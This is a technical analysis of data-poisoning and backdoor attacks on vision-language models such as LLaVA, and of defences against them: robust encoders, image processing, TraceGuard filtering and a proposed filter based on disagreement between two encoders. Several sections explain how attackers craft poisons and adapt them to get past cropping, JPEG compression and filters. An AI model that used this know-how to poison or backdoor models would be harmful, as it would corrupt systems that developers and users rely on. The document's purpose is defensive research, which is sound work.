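The main reason to expect similar protection in a VLM is that the attack also depends on matching the target's features in a frozen network. Croce and colleagues' image-filtering attack on a FARE encoder had a budget of twice the training radius, as did the CIFAR-10 poisons in the test with radius 8/255, and most attempts failed in both cases.

How much protection remains is harder to predict because the trained parts of the two models are so different. The last layer of ResNet-18 has about 5,000 weights and can only draw straight boundaries between classes in feature space. Shadowcast's victim model trains many millions of LoRA weights in a language model, which could learn to react to a small shift in an image's features that a linear classifier would ignore. But Shadowcast's victim sees each poison only once, while the ResNet's last layer trained for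 40 epochs.

The attackers' tasks also differ. On CIFAR-10, 500 poisons surrounded a single target image. Shadowcast used about a tenth as many to change answers about a whole subject, and each poison imitated a different photo. A robust encoder might leave too few working poisons to form a consistent pattern. But the attacker doesn't need to change the answer for any particular photo of Trump, so a few good collisions in the right region could be enough.

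Larger images may favour the attacker. By the earlier linear estimate, a perturbation matched to the encoder's derivatives is about 580 times as effective as a random one on a LLaVA-1.5 image, but only about 55 times as effective on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. Adversarial training reduces this advantage at both sizes, but we can't infer the size of the reduction on large images from a result on tiny ones.

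Another difference is that the ResNet in the main tests had already trained on the same ten classes that the attacker later targeted when the developer froze it. Geiping and colleagues consider this easier for the attacker than a move to unfamiliar data, because all the features are already relevant to the task. If so, attacking a VLM would be harder than their results suggest.

One of their own tests suggests the opposite. They ran Zhu and colleagues' Convex Polytope attack on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and retrained the last layer for only ten epochs. Poison immunity reduced the attack's success from 90% (±10.00) to 40% (±16.32), a much weaker effect than in the main tests. The large errors and different training settings make it hard to tell why the effect was weaker. But a robust CLIP in LLaVA is in a similar position, because FARE hardens it on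 ImageNet photos and the attacker may choose other kinds of images, such as politicians or dashboard lights.

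## How could poisoning still succeed with a robust encoder?

A robust encoder limits how far small pixel changes can move an image's features. An attacker can still make larger changes, choose subjects whose features are already close together, or use a poison that doesn't rely on small changes to make features collide. The developer can also accidentally weaken the protection by continuing to train the encoder.

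### Poisons designed for adversarially trained models

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who prepares for adversarial training. The developer adversarially trains an image classifier from scratch on partly poisoned data. The attacker wants the trained classifier to mislabel one unaltered target image.

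The attack uses gradient matching, which makes the poisons change the weights much as training on the mislabelled target would. Zhang and colleagues computed these changes on a robust model they had trained to imitate the developer's. They also favoured poisons with a high loss, because adversarial training, which alters inputs to raise their loss, then has little left to change.

The developer trained against perturbations of up to 2/255, and the attacker could use poison perturbations of up to 16/255. The attacker altered 4% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and 0.5% in Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photos in 200 classes. The attacker made the poisons with ResNet-18, and the developer used either ResNet-18 or VGG-11.

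| Dataset and developer's network | Success with poisons made on an ordinary model | Success with poisons made on a robust model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0% | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 0% | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 32.5% | 97.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-11 | 0% | 0% |

The attack therefore depended heavily on imitating the defense, and it failed when the developer used another architecture. But on Tiny ImageNet, 80% of the attacks on VGG-11 succeeded if someone also perturbed the target image slightly when using the model.

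The poison budget was eight times the training radius, which favours the attacker. At 8/255, the poisons didn't always work on CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues say that only a budget above the training radius can mislead the model about an unaltered target. Training time also mattered in one test, where the same poisoned dataset failed in all eight runs of 40 epochs and succeeded in all eight runs of 80 epochs. By epoch 80, the model's robust accuracy on test images had passed its peak and was falling, which researchers call robust overfitting. A developer can stop training earlier, but the poisons barely change the accuracy curves, so the curves don't reveal them.

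A frozen encoder should make gradient matching harder. Suppose the developer trains only a linear last layer. For an image with features u, the gradient of the usual loss is e uᵀ, where e lists the differences between the predicted probabilities and the label. If the target has features v and differences e′, then

cos(e uᵀ, e′ vᵀ) = cos(e, e′) · cos(u, v)

A ResNet's final features are never negative, so cos(u, v) can't be negative, and the two gradients can't be more similar in direction than the two feature vectors. Gradient matching therefore requires the features to collide, at least in direction, and a robust encoder resists it for the same reason it resists feature-collision poisoning. A VLM has many trainable layers with more complicated gradients, which may give the attacker more freedom, but those layers still receive information about the image only through the encoder's features.

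### How large the training radius has to be

Shadowcast's perturbation budget exceeds the training radius of the available FARE and TeCoA encoders for LLaVA. Research on availability poisons shows in most detail how budget and radius interact, but it is only a rough guide to Shadowcast. Availability poisons lower overall accuracy instead of redirecting one subject to another, and the attacker usually alters the whole training set.

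*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) compares training radii on CIFAR-10 data altered by up to 8/255 with three kinds of availability poison. One of them, RobustEM, is designed to withstand adversarial training. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on clean test images.

| Training radius | Region-16 | Error-minimizing noise | RobustEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 19.86% | 10.09% | 25.30% |
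| 2/255 | 29.57% | 10.13% | 28.50% |
| 3/255 | 50.09% | 18.64% | 33.74% |
| 4/255 | 72.13% | 69.92% | 46.01% |
| 6/255 | 77.03% | 76.53% | 76.69% |
| 8/255 | 72.65% | 72.13% | 72.19% |
| 16/255 | 62.78% | 61.70% | 53.34% |

Adversarial training at a radius of 2/255 hardly helped, while 4/255 recovered most of the accuracy for two of the three poisons. Accuracy was highest at 6/255, still below the poison budget, and then fell because adversarial training itself reduces accuracy more at larger radii. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) also describes availability poisons as fragile even when the training radius is smaller than the poison budget. These results give developers some reason to choose FARE at 4/255 over FARE at 2/255.

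The thresholds may differ for feature collisions. In the 2023 study, training with a single-step attack restored about as much accuracy as training with a ten-step one, because it only had to break up simple patterns the poisons added. A collision has no such pattern, since the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each pair of photos.

*Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called EntF, for "entangled features", that lowers accuracy even when the training radius equals the poison budget. Many researchers had assumed that a radius at least that large makes such poisons nearly harmless. With both set to 8/255, EntF lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier by 13.31%, as much as discarding 83% of the training data would. Earlier attacks had about a seventh of this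 effect.

*A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions of EntF. One pushes each image's features away from the centre of its own class, and the other pulls them towards the centre of the nearest other class. The second resembles a feature collision, with a class centre in place of a target photo. Its success suggests that features which survive adversarial training can still be made to overlap with those of a neighbouring class. A larger training radius can't be relied on to prevent this, because Wen and colleagues report that the attack also works against larger radii and stronger defenses. But a drop of 13% after altering the training data is far smaller than the collapse in the table's first row, and it doesn't show that an attacker could choose which two subjects the model confuses.

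Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, aimed instead to make an adversarially trained model less robust. Their perturbations make each training image easier to classify correctly, so the model learns to rely on faint patterns that an attacker can later reverse.

A simplified version of their mathematical example shows why this works. Suppose each image has one strong feature and many weak ones, and each weak feature averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A poisoner who can change each feature by up to 2 raises the weak ones to +3 in the cat images and lowers them to −3 in the dog images. During adversarial training with a radius of 2, the simulated attack can only lower +3 to +1, which still indicates a cat, so the model learns to use the weak features. At inference, an attack of size 2 on an unaltered cat image turns +1 into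 −1, and the many weak features together can outweigh the strong one. With a training radius of 3, the simulated attack would have reduced the poisoned weak features to 0, and the model would have learned to ignore them.

On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues altered every training image by up to 8/255 and adversarially trained a model with the same radius. Accuracy on unaltered test images rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, but accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong inference-time attacks, fell from 46.99% to 35.44%. A developer who measured only accuracy on unaltered images would have thought the model had improved.

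Training with a larger radius can counter this attack. A radius of twice the poison budget ε is provably always enough, because any image within ε of an original is within 2ε of its poisoned version. In practice, a radius of 14/255 brought accuracy under AutoAttack back to 48.63%, with 80.00% clean accuracy. The attack also needs to poison a large share of the data. When 80% of the images were clean, robust accuracy was almost the same as without poisoning.

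This attack is a greater threat to a robust encoder trained on web images, as ΔCLIP is, than to one fine-tuned on a trusted copy of ImageNet. It could help a later collision attack by making the encoder's features easier to move, but the attacker would first have to control much of the encoder's training data.

### Subjects that are already close together

An attacker can look for subjects that are close in feature space, as well as for close pairs of photos. Ranking pairs of subjects by distance needs only one average feature vector per subject. The pull version of EntF similarly moves each image towards the nearest class.

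Zhang and colleagues found Tiny ImageNet easier to poison than CIFAR-10, with success at a budget of 8/255, and concluded that models with more classes are more vulnerable. Classes probably do lie closer together when there are 200 of them, but the share of a class that the attacker altered could also explain the difference. On Tiny ImageNet, the attacker altered 0.5% of the 100,000 training images, all from one class, which is all 500 images in that class. On CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 2,000 of a class's 5,000 images.

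Collision poisons can fail even when the subjects are similar, as they almost always did in Jian and Yang's tests with the colours of cars and traffic lights. An attacker who uses only similar subjects also has much less choice of what to attack. For example, someone who wants a model to misidentify a particular politician can't switch to another person whose features are more convenient.

Some close pairs are still dangerous to confuse, such as two warning lights or two similar-looking pills. A developer can compute the same ranking as the attacker, pick out these pairs, and add verified photos of both subjects to the training data. These photos give the model correct text for features near the target. The developer can then test the finished model on those pairs, because general accuracy scores would hardly reflect mistakes on them.

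### Attacks that don't need a small perturbation

The simplest alternative is to pair an unaltered photo of Trump with a caption about Biden. No encoder can prevent this, but a person reviewing the data could see that the caption doesn't match the photo.

An attacker could also plant a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until an image contains a trigger, such as a small patch, and then makes it give the answer the attacker chose. In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared backdoor attacks on four VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL. Four earlier methods that combine a trigger with altered text succeeded 88% to 95% of the time when the models described images.

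Guo and colleagues designed CBV to keep the original captions. Its trigger is a universal perturbation, a single faint pattern that they optimized against CLIP and can add to any image. To make a poison, they find the most important region of a clean image and redraw it with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. At each step, they use CLIP to steer the drawing towards the features of a different image that contains the trigger and towards that image's text. The finished poison looks natural and keeps the clean image's caption, so the VLM learns to connect that caption with the features of the triggered image.

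The goal in the main experiments was to make models call people "dogs" when the trigger was present. With 5% of the training data poisoned, CBV succeeded 84% to 88% of the time in image description and 84% to 86% in question answering. Earlier backdoor attacks that left labels unchanged, designed for image or video classifiers, succeeded less than 15% of the time in both tasks. Shadowcast succeeded 56% to 58% of the time in image description, but Guo and colleagues had adapted it to a task with triggers, which it wasn't designed for.

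CBV limits the region it redraws but not how much any pixel may change, so the displacement bound doesn't apply to its poisons. An attacker could also replace CLIP with a robust encoder when steering the diffusion model. The earlier experiments on robust features suggest that the poisoned image might then have to show recognisable parts of the image it imitates. But a diffusion model could blend those parts into the scene, and a caption that mentions only the main subject might still seem right.

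A robust encoder has a better chance against CBV's trigger, because the trigger is a universal perturbation that attacks CLIP at inference time, and a robust encoder should react to it less. However, when Guo and colleagues used a patch as the trigger, CBV still succeeded in 78.40% of cases in image description, compared with 84.27% for the universal perturbation. A patch can change a few pixels by any amount, so it falls outside the small perturbations that the encoder was trained to resist. All four VLMs tested had ordinary encoders, so the effect of a robust encoder on either trigger is inferred.

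### Does adversarial training make backdoors easier to plant?

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that networks became more vulnerable to backdoors as they became more robust to inference-time attacks. If this held generally, a developer who used a robust encoder to defend against feature collisions might make the model more vulnerable to backdoors.

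The review summary that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper questioned this description. According to the summary, the results show that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up a trigger more readily when it always appears with the same, correctly labelled class. This narrower claim concerns one type of trigger and doesn't imply that robustness helps backdoors in general.

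Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested the claim on CIFAR-10 with several triggers and training radii. One trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard added to 0.5% of the training images, all from the attacker's chosen class. Consistent with Weng and colleagues, the attack's success rate rose with the radius up to 12/255. It reached 100%, while clean accuracy fell to about 80%. At 16/255 the attack almost always failed, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

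Adversarial training worked much better against a trigger that faintly overlaid a Hello Kitty picture on the whole image than against the checkerboard. A radius of 4/255 reduced the attack's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, with 87.17% clean accuracy. The difference makes sense because adversarial training with a small radius teaches a model to ignore faint patterns. The checkerboard changes a few pixels strongly, so it becomes one of the most reliable clues left.

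Gao and colleagues defended better against patches with spatial adversarial training, which distorts the checkerboard by shifting pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Training on both kinds of perturbation lowered the average success rate of seven backdoor attacks from 97.24% to 2.44%, but it also lowered average clean accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. The combination worked less well on CIFAR-100, where one overlay trigger still succeeded in 22.88% of cases and clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 57%.

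All these experiments used adversarial training on the poisoned images. A FARE encoder that a developer trains on trusted images and then freezes never learns the trigger, so the trade-off doesn't directly apply to it. The VLM's language model could still learn the trigger if the encoder's features reveal it. They probably do when the trigger is a visible patch, since the features must preserve small, high-contrast details for the VLM to read small signs. The encoder therefore probably offers little protection against visible triggers.

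### Training that also changes the encoder

A robust encoder remains useful when it stays frozen, as in LLaVA's recipe. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5 with robust encoders, using its usual two stages. They chose encoders produced by large-scale adversarial training on images and text, without requiring the features to stay close to CLIP's.

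Under strong inference-time attacks, these models scored on average 28 points higher on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human-written captions, than models with swapped-in encoders such as FARE. Their accuracy in visual question answering was 11.7% higher. They also did better under attacks at 8/255, where FARE trained at 4/255 offered only limited robustness. Such an encoder may therefore also be a better choice against collisions at Shadowcast's budget, although the tests involved no poisoned training data.

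Poisoning is a greater risk if the developer unfreezes the encoder. Ordinary instruction tuning computes its loss on the training images as they are, without adding perturbations, so it doesn't penalize the encoder for becoming sensitive to small changes again. FARE makes an encoder robust with little computation, so removing that robustness may also take little. How much robustness the encoder loses will depend on the learning rate, the length of training and how many of its weights are trainable.

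Unfreezing the encoder can also help the defender, because the encoder may learn to undo a collision, as Shafahi and colleagues' small classifier did with a single poison. But Styborski and colleagues found that ordinary training made a classifier more sensitive to the poisons' perturbations, and Zhang and colleagues' poisons worked even when the whole network was trained adversarially.

The developer again gets some protection from acting after the attacker, because poisons made for the robust encoder's original weights may not exploit the weaknesses that appear during tuning. The attacker would have to imitate the tuning as well to anticipate those weaknesses. Lost robustness is a more serious problem if the developer later collects more untrusted data and trains the same encoder on it, especially if the tuned weights are public by then.

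Keeping the encoder frozen avoids the problem. If it has to learn an unfamiliar kind of image, such as medical scans, the developer could add a FARE-like term to the training loss:

L = L_text + λ ‖F(z) − F_R(x)‖²

Here L_text is the usual loss on the answer, F_R is a frozen copy of the robust encoder, and z is the perturbed version of x that moves the features farthest from F_R(x). The weight λ sets how strongly training preserves the robust features. Training with this loss again requires searching for a perturbation at every step, and a large λ would also stop the encoder from learning much about the new images. A precaution that takes less compute is to attack the encoder on the same set of photos before and after tuning and compare how far the attack moves their patch vectors.

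## Do filtering and image processing stop the same poisons?

A developer who wants to keep the ordinary encoder can either crop or compress every training image to try to destroy the perturbations, or find the poisoned pairs and delete them. Researchers have tested both defenses on VLMs, and their results are a baseline for judging a robust encoder.

### Cropping, resizing and compression

An attacker fits a perturbation to exact pixel positions. Cropping and resizing shift it relative to the encoder's image patches, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, which makes up much of the perturbation. Either kind of processing could break a collision while leaving the picture recognisable.

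Xu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with random resizing and cropping. Shadowcast remained effective on all four tasks, even though the attacker had not prepared for this. When the attacker used the same transformations while crafting the poisons, the attack became stronger. This takes only a small change to the method. At each step of projected gradient descent, the program randomly transforms the current image before computing its features. Over many steps, it approximately solves

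minimise the average over transformations A of ‖F(A(x)) − F(t)‖ subject to ‖x − b‖∞ ≤ ε

The resulting poison stays close to the target's features under most crops.

In a separate test, Xu and colleagues compressed all training images as JPEGs, and Shadowcast remained effective on three of the four tasks. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which blocks the gradients an attacker needs. The attacker can get around this by using a smooth approximation of JPEG when crafting the poisons. Doing so raised the success rate in most cases.

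Jian and Yang ran similar tests on DPOison-VL, their attack on preference training. It uses gradient matching rather than feature collision, altering images by up to 8/255 so that training on them pushes the model towards the wrong answer about the target images.

Without image processing, poisons making up 2% of the data succeeded in 79.8% of cases on the Biden and Trump task and 98.0% on the traffic-light task. When Jian and Yang randomly resized or cropped the poison images before training, the attack still succeeded in about 90% of cases on the Biden and Trump task with 3% poisons, and at a similar rate on the traffic-light task with 4%. JPEG compression kept success low on a task about car colours, even with more poisons, but attacks on the other two tasks still succeeded with enough poisons. Clean accuracy stayed high throughout. The processing usually increased the number of poisons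 the attacker needed, and Jian and Yang describe no attempt to adapt the poisons to it.

A robust encoder should better resist an attacker who prepares for the defense, because its training simulates an attacker who can compute gradients through the encoder.

### Filters that look for odd examples

Li and colleagues tested several defenses against Shadowcast, using the same collection of 3,500 image descriptions as Xu and colleagues. CLIPScore filtering deletes pairs whose image and text features have a low cosine similarity. VDC uses a VLM to check whether the text fits the image. Detect-CLIP looks for examples in unusually sparse regions of feature space. TraceGuard is Li and colleagues' own filter, and RobustIT changes the training instead of the data.

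| Defense | Poisons removed | Clean data removed | Change in attack success (points) | Change in clean performance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore filtering | 0% | 5.18% | −0.17 | +0.50 |
| VDC | 14% | 23.41% | −0.17 | +1.67 |
| Detect-CLIP | 50% | 4.97% | +0.50 | +0.83 |
| RobustIT | none | none | −89.50 | −13.67 |
| TraceGuard | 100% | 7.39% | −97.00 | −18.83 |

CLIPScore filtering and VDC removed a smaller share of the poisons than of the clean data, so deleting the same number of pairs at random would have removed more poisons. Both methods filter out pairs whose text doesn't match the image, but Shadowcast uses matching text.

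Detect-CLIP removed half of the poisons without weakening the attack. The removal rates are consistent with about 100 poisons in the data, which would leave about 50. Xu and colleagues needed only 50 for a success rate above 95% on their Trump-to-Biden task. A robust encoder that blocked half of the collisions might also fail to weaken the attack.

Jian and Yang tried three filters of the same kind as Detect-CLIP on the car and traffic-light tasks. If a filter can delete 10% of the data, deleting at random would catch 10% of the poisons. The best filter caught 8.46% or 12.93%, depending on which CLIP version supplied the features, and the other two caught less than 1%. Their results are so far below chance that they suggest the poisons lie in dense regions. This is plausible because many of the poisons show the same kind of object, and the attacker may use one image in several pairs. Two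 filters did stop a collision attack completely in Geiping and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, but the conditions favoured the defender.

### How comparing neighbours exposes a collision

TraceGuard compares each example with the rest of the data. For an ordinary photo of Biden, images with similar features usually come with texts similar to the photo's own. A collision poison has Trump-like features, so its nearest images may show Trump while its nearest texts are about Biden.

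One of TraceGuard's measures expresses this mismatch as

disagreement of example i = ‖ (P_x P_y)ᵢ − (P_y P_x)ᵢ ‖

Each row of P_x divides a total weight of one among an example's ten nearest images, and P_y does the same for texts. The product P_x P_y describes moving from an example to one with a similar image, then to one with similar text. P_y P_x describes the same two moves in the opposite order. For a typical clean example, both orders lead to mostly the same examples.

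With a threshold that flagged 5% of the clean data, this measure alone caught 90% of Shadowcast's poisons, compared with 2% for image-text similarity. Li and colleagues have evidence that the measure detects more than the addition of a hundred examples about one subject, which might stand out even without any perturbation. They made weaker versions of the attack with the same number of poisons, which succeeded in 10% and 55% of cases instead of 97.2%. The stronger the attack, the further its poisons' disagreement scores were from those of clean data.

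TraceGuard combines six measures, some of which use the wording of the text. One of these tests whether deleting a phrase makes the text more similar to the texts of the nearest images. Shadowcast is vulnerable to this test because it instructs its language model to mention the desired concept, such as "Joe Biden", in every text. TraceGuard then ranks the examples and determines how many to remove, without being given the number of poisons or training the VLM. The computation took roughly 30 to 55 minutes for data sets of about 100,000 examples.

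### Where the clean performance went

A loss of 18.83 points seems large for removing 7.39% of the clean data. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained the model after removing different parts of the data to find the cause.

| Examples removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.17% | 90.17% |
| TraceGuard's selection | 0.17% | 72.00% |
| All poisons and nothing else | 0.17% | 69.50% |
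| Random clean examples, as many as TraceGuard removed | 98.17% | 93.00% |

Even a perfect filter would have lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 points, so TraceGuard's mistakes can't explain the loss. The poisons apparently helped the model on the clean test. They consist of pictures with accurate descriptions, so they may have taught the model to recognise something in the test or to answer in the expected way. The benefit seems narrow, because the poisons barely changed the VizWiz and GQA scores in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

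The poisoned model is therefore a misleading baseline. A model trained only on the clean data is a fairer one, and it scored 69.50%. TraceGuard scored slightly higher than that, and RobustIT's loss of 13.67 points may not be a real loss either. But on VL-Trojan, a backdoor attack on instruction tuning, RobustIT reduced clean performance by 92.40 points, compared with 1.19 points for TraceGuard. An experiment with a robust encoder would need the same clean-only baseline, or researchers could blame the encoder for a loss that comes from neutralising the poisons.

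None of the ten existing defenses in Li and colleagues' comparison is a robust encoder. They include filters, changes to training, repairs of finished models and a detector for altered inputs, and only four were suitable for testing on Shadowcast. TraceGuard's result is the best available for this attack, but it doesn't show whether a robust encoder would do better or worse on the same data.

### Where TraceGuard fails

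TraceGuard takes its features from CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller model than LLaVA's encoder. Its success against Shadowcast depended heavily on that choice.

| Encoder used by TraceGuard | Shadowcast poisons removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 100% | 7.39% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2% | 5.09% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 3% | 11.28% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 100% | 49.90% |
| SigLIP Base | 100% | 7.39% |

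In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the default encoder removed at least 90% of the poisons in each of 19 attack configurations. But ViT-B/16, which differs from the default mainly in using smaller patches, missed almost every Shadowcast poison, so a developer can't assume that the default will work as well against a new attack.

An attacker who knows about TraceGuard can also try to make the poisons harder to detect. Li and colleagues tested this on three other attacks, of which MP-Nav is the most similar to Shadowcast. TraceGuard still removed every poison after they varied the wording of MP-Nav's texts. Changing the images to make their neighbours agree better lowered the share removed to 75%, but it also meant giving up the collision, and the attack's success without any defense fell from 94.33% to 3.89%.

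This trade-off may be less severe for an attacker who searches longer. The program searched for these image changes for only 40 steps, with two attempts, while Xu and colleagues used 2,000 steps to craft each Shadowcast poison. For Text-Guided Backdoor, an attack on image retrieval, simply using two wordings instead of one reduced the share of poisons removed from 100% to 12.67%, and the attack's average success after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%.

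TraceGuard also removes examples from data sets that contain no poisons. It deleted 5% to 10% of the examples in clean data sets that came from one source, and 20% of one that mixed several sources. Within the mixture, the losses ranged from 5.73% to 41.42% depending on the source, so the filter could remove much more of one kind of image than another. Developers often combine sources, and most of their data sets probably contain no Shadowcast poisons, so this may be the more common problem in practice.

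### Disagreement between two encoders as a warning

A robust encoder could also filter the training data. The developer would run every training image through both ordinary CLIP and a FARE encoder, then inspect or delete the images whose features differ most between the two. FARE suits this purpose because its training keeps the features of clean images close to CLIP's. A Shadowcast poison made for CLIP should have Trump-like features in CLIP and, if the robust encoder resists the perturbation, Biden-like features in FARE. Xu, Li, Jian and their colleagues did not test this filter, so the evidence for it comes from measurements made for other purposes.

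The signal could be strong, judging by the distances Schlarmann and colleagues measured. On clean images, the features of FARE trained at 4/255 differ from CLIP's by a root-mean-square distance of about 7. An attack within 4/255 moved CLIP's features by about 30, while an attack aimed at FARE left FARE's features within about 9 of CLIP's features for the clean image. On images attacked through CLIP, the two encoders should therefore differ by at least 30 − 9 = 21, three times the distance on clean images. But a collision doesn't push features as far as possible, so the difference for a real poison would depend on how far apart the features of its two subjects are.

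The filter would also limit an attacker who knows about it. Write F₀ for ordinary CLIP, F_R for the robust encoder and τ for the largest difference the filter accepts. For a base image b and a poison x that passes the filter,

‖F₀(x) − F₀(b)‖ ≤ ‖F₀(x) − F_R(x)‖ + ‖F_R(x) − F₀(b)‖ ≤ τ + √L

where L is again the largest value of FARE's loss at the base image. With τ = 10 and √L = 9, a poison could move CLIP's features by at most 19 instead of about 30. To move them further, the attacker would have to move the robust encoder's features too, which is what its training makes difficult.

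The developer could then train and use the VLM with ordinary CLIP, avoiding any loss of accuracy on clean images that a robust encoder might cause. The filter would need only one extra pass per image if the developer already computes CLIP's features. It would not need the base image, the text or any neighbours, so it could work even if the data contained very few poisons.

The caption could help decide doubtful cases. FARE's image features remain comparable with CLIP's text features, so the developer could check whether the caption fits the image's FARE features or its CLIP features better. If a caption about Biden fitted the FARE features well but the CLIP features badly, that would point to a collision. If it fitted both badly, the image would more likely be mislabelled or just unusual.

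Unusual images are also the most likely to cause false alarms. FARE was trained to match CLIP on ImageNet photos, so the two encoders may differ much more on charts, screenshots or medical scans. A single threshold could then delete most of one kind of clean data, much as TraceGuard did with its mixed sources. The developer could use images known to be clean to set a separate threshold for each source.

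The bound also holds only within FARE's training radius and only for the class token, as does the bound for a robust encoder inside the VLM. A filter for LLaVA would therefore have to compare the patch vectors as well. Whether it could detect a collision would depend on how closely FARE's patch vectors match CLIP's on clean images.
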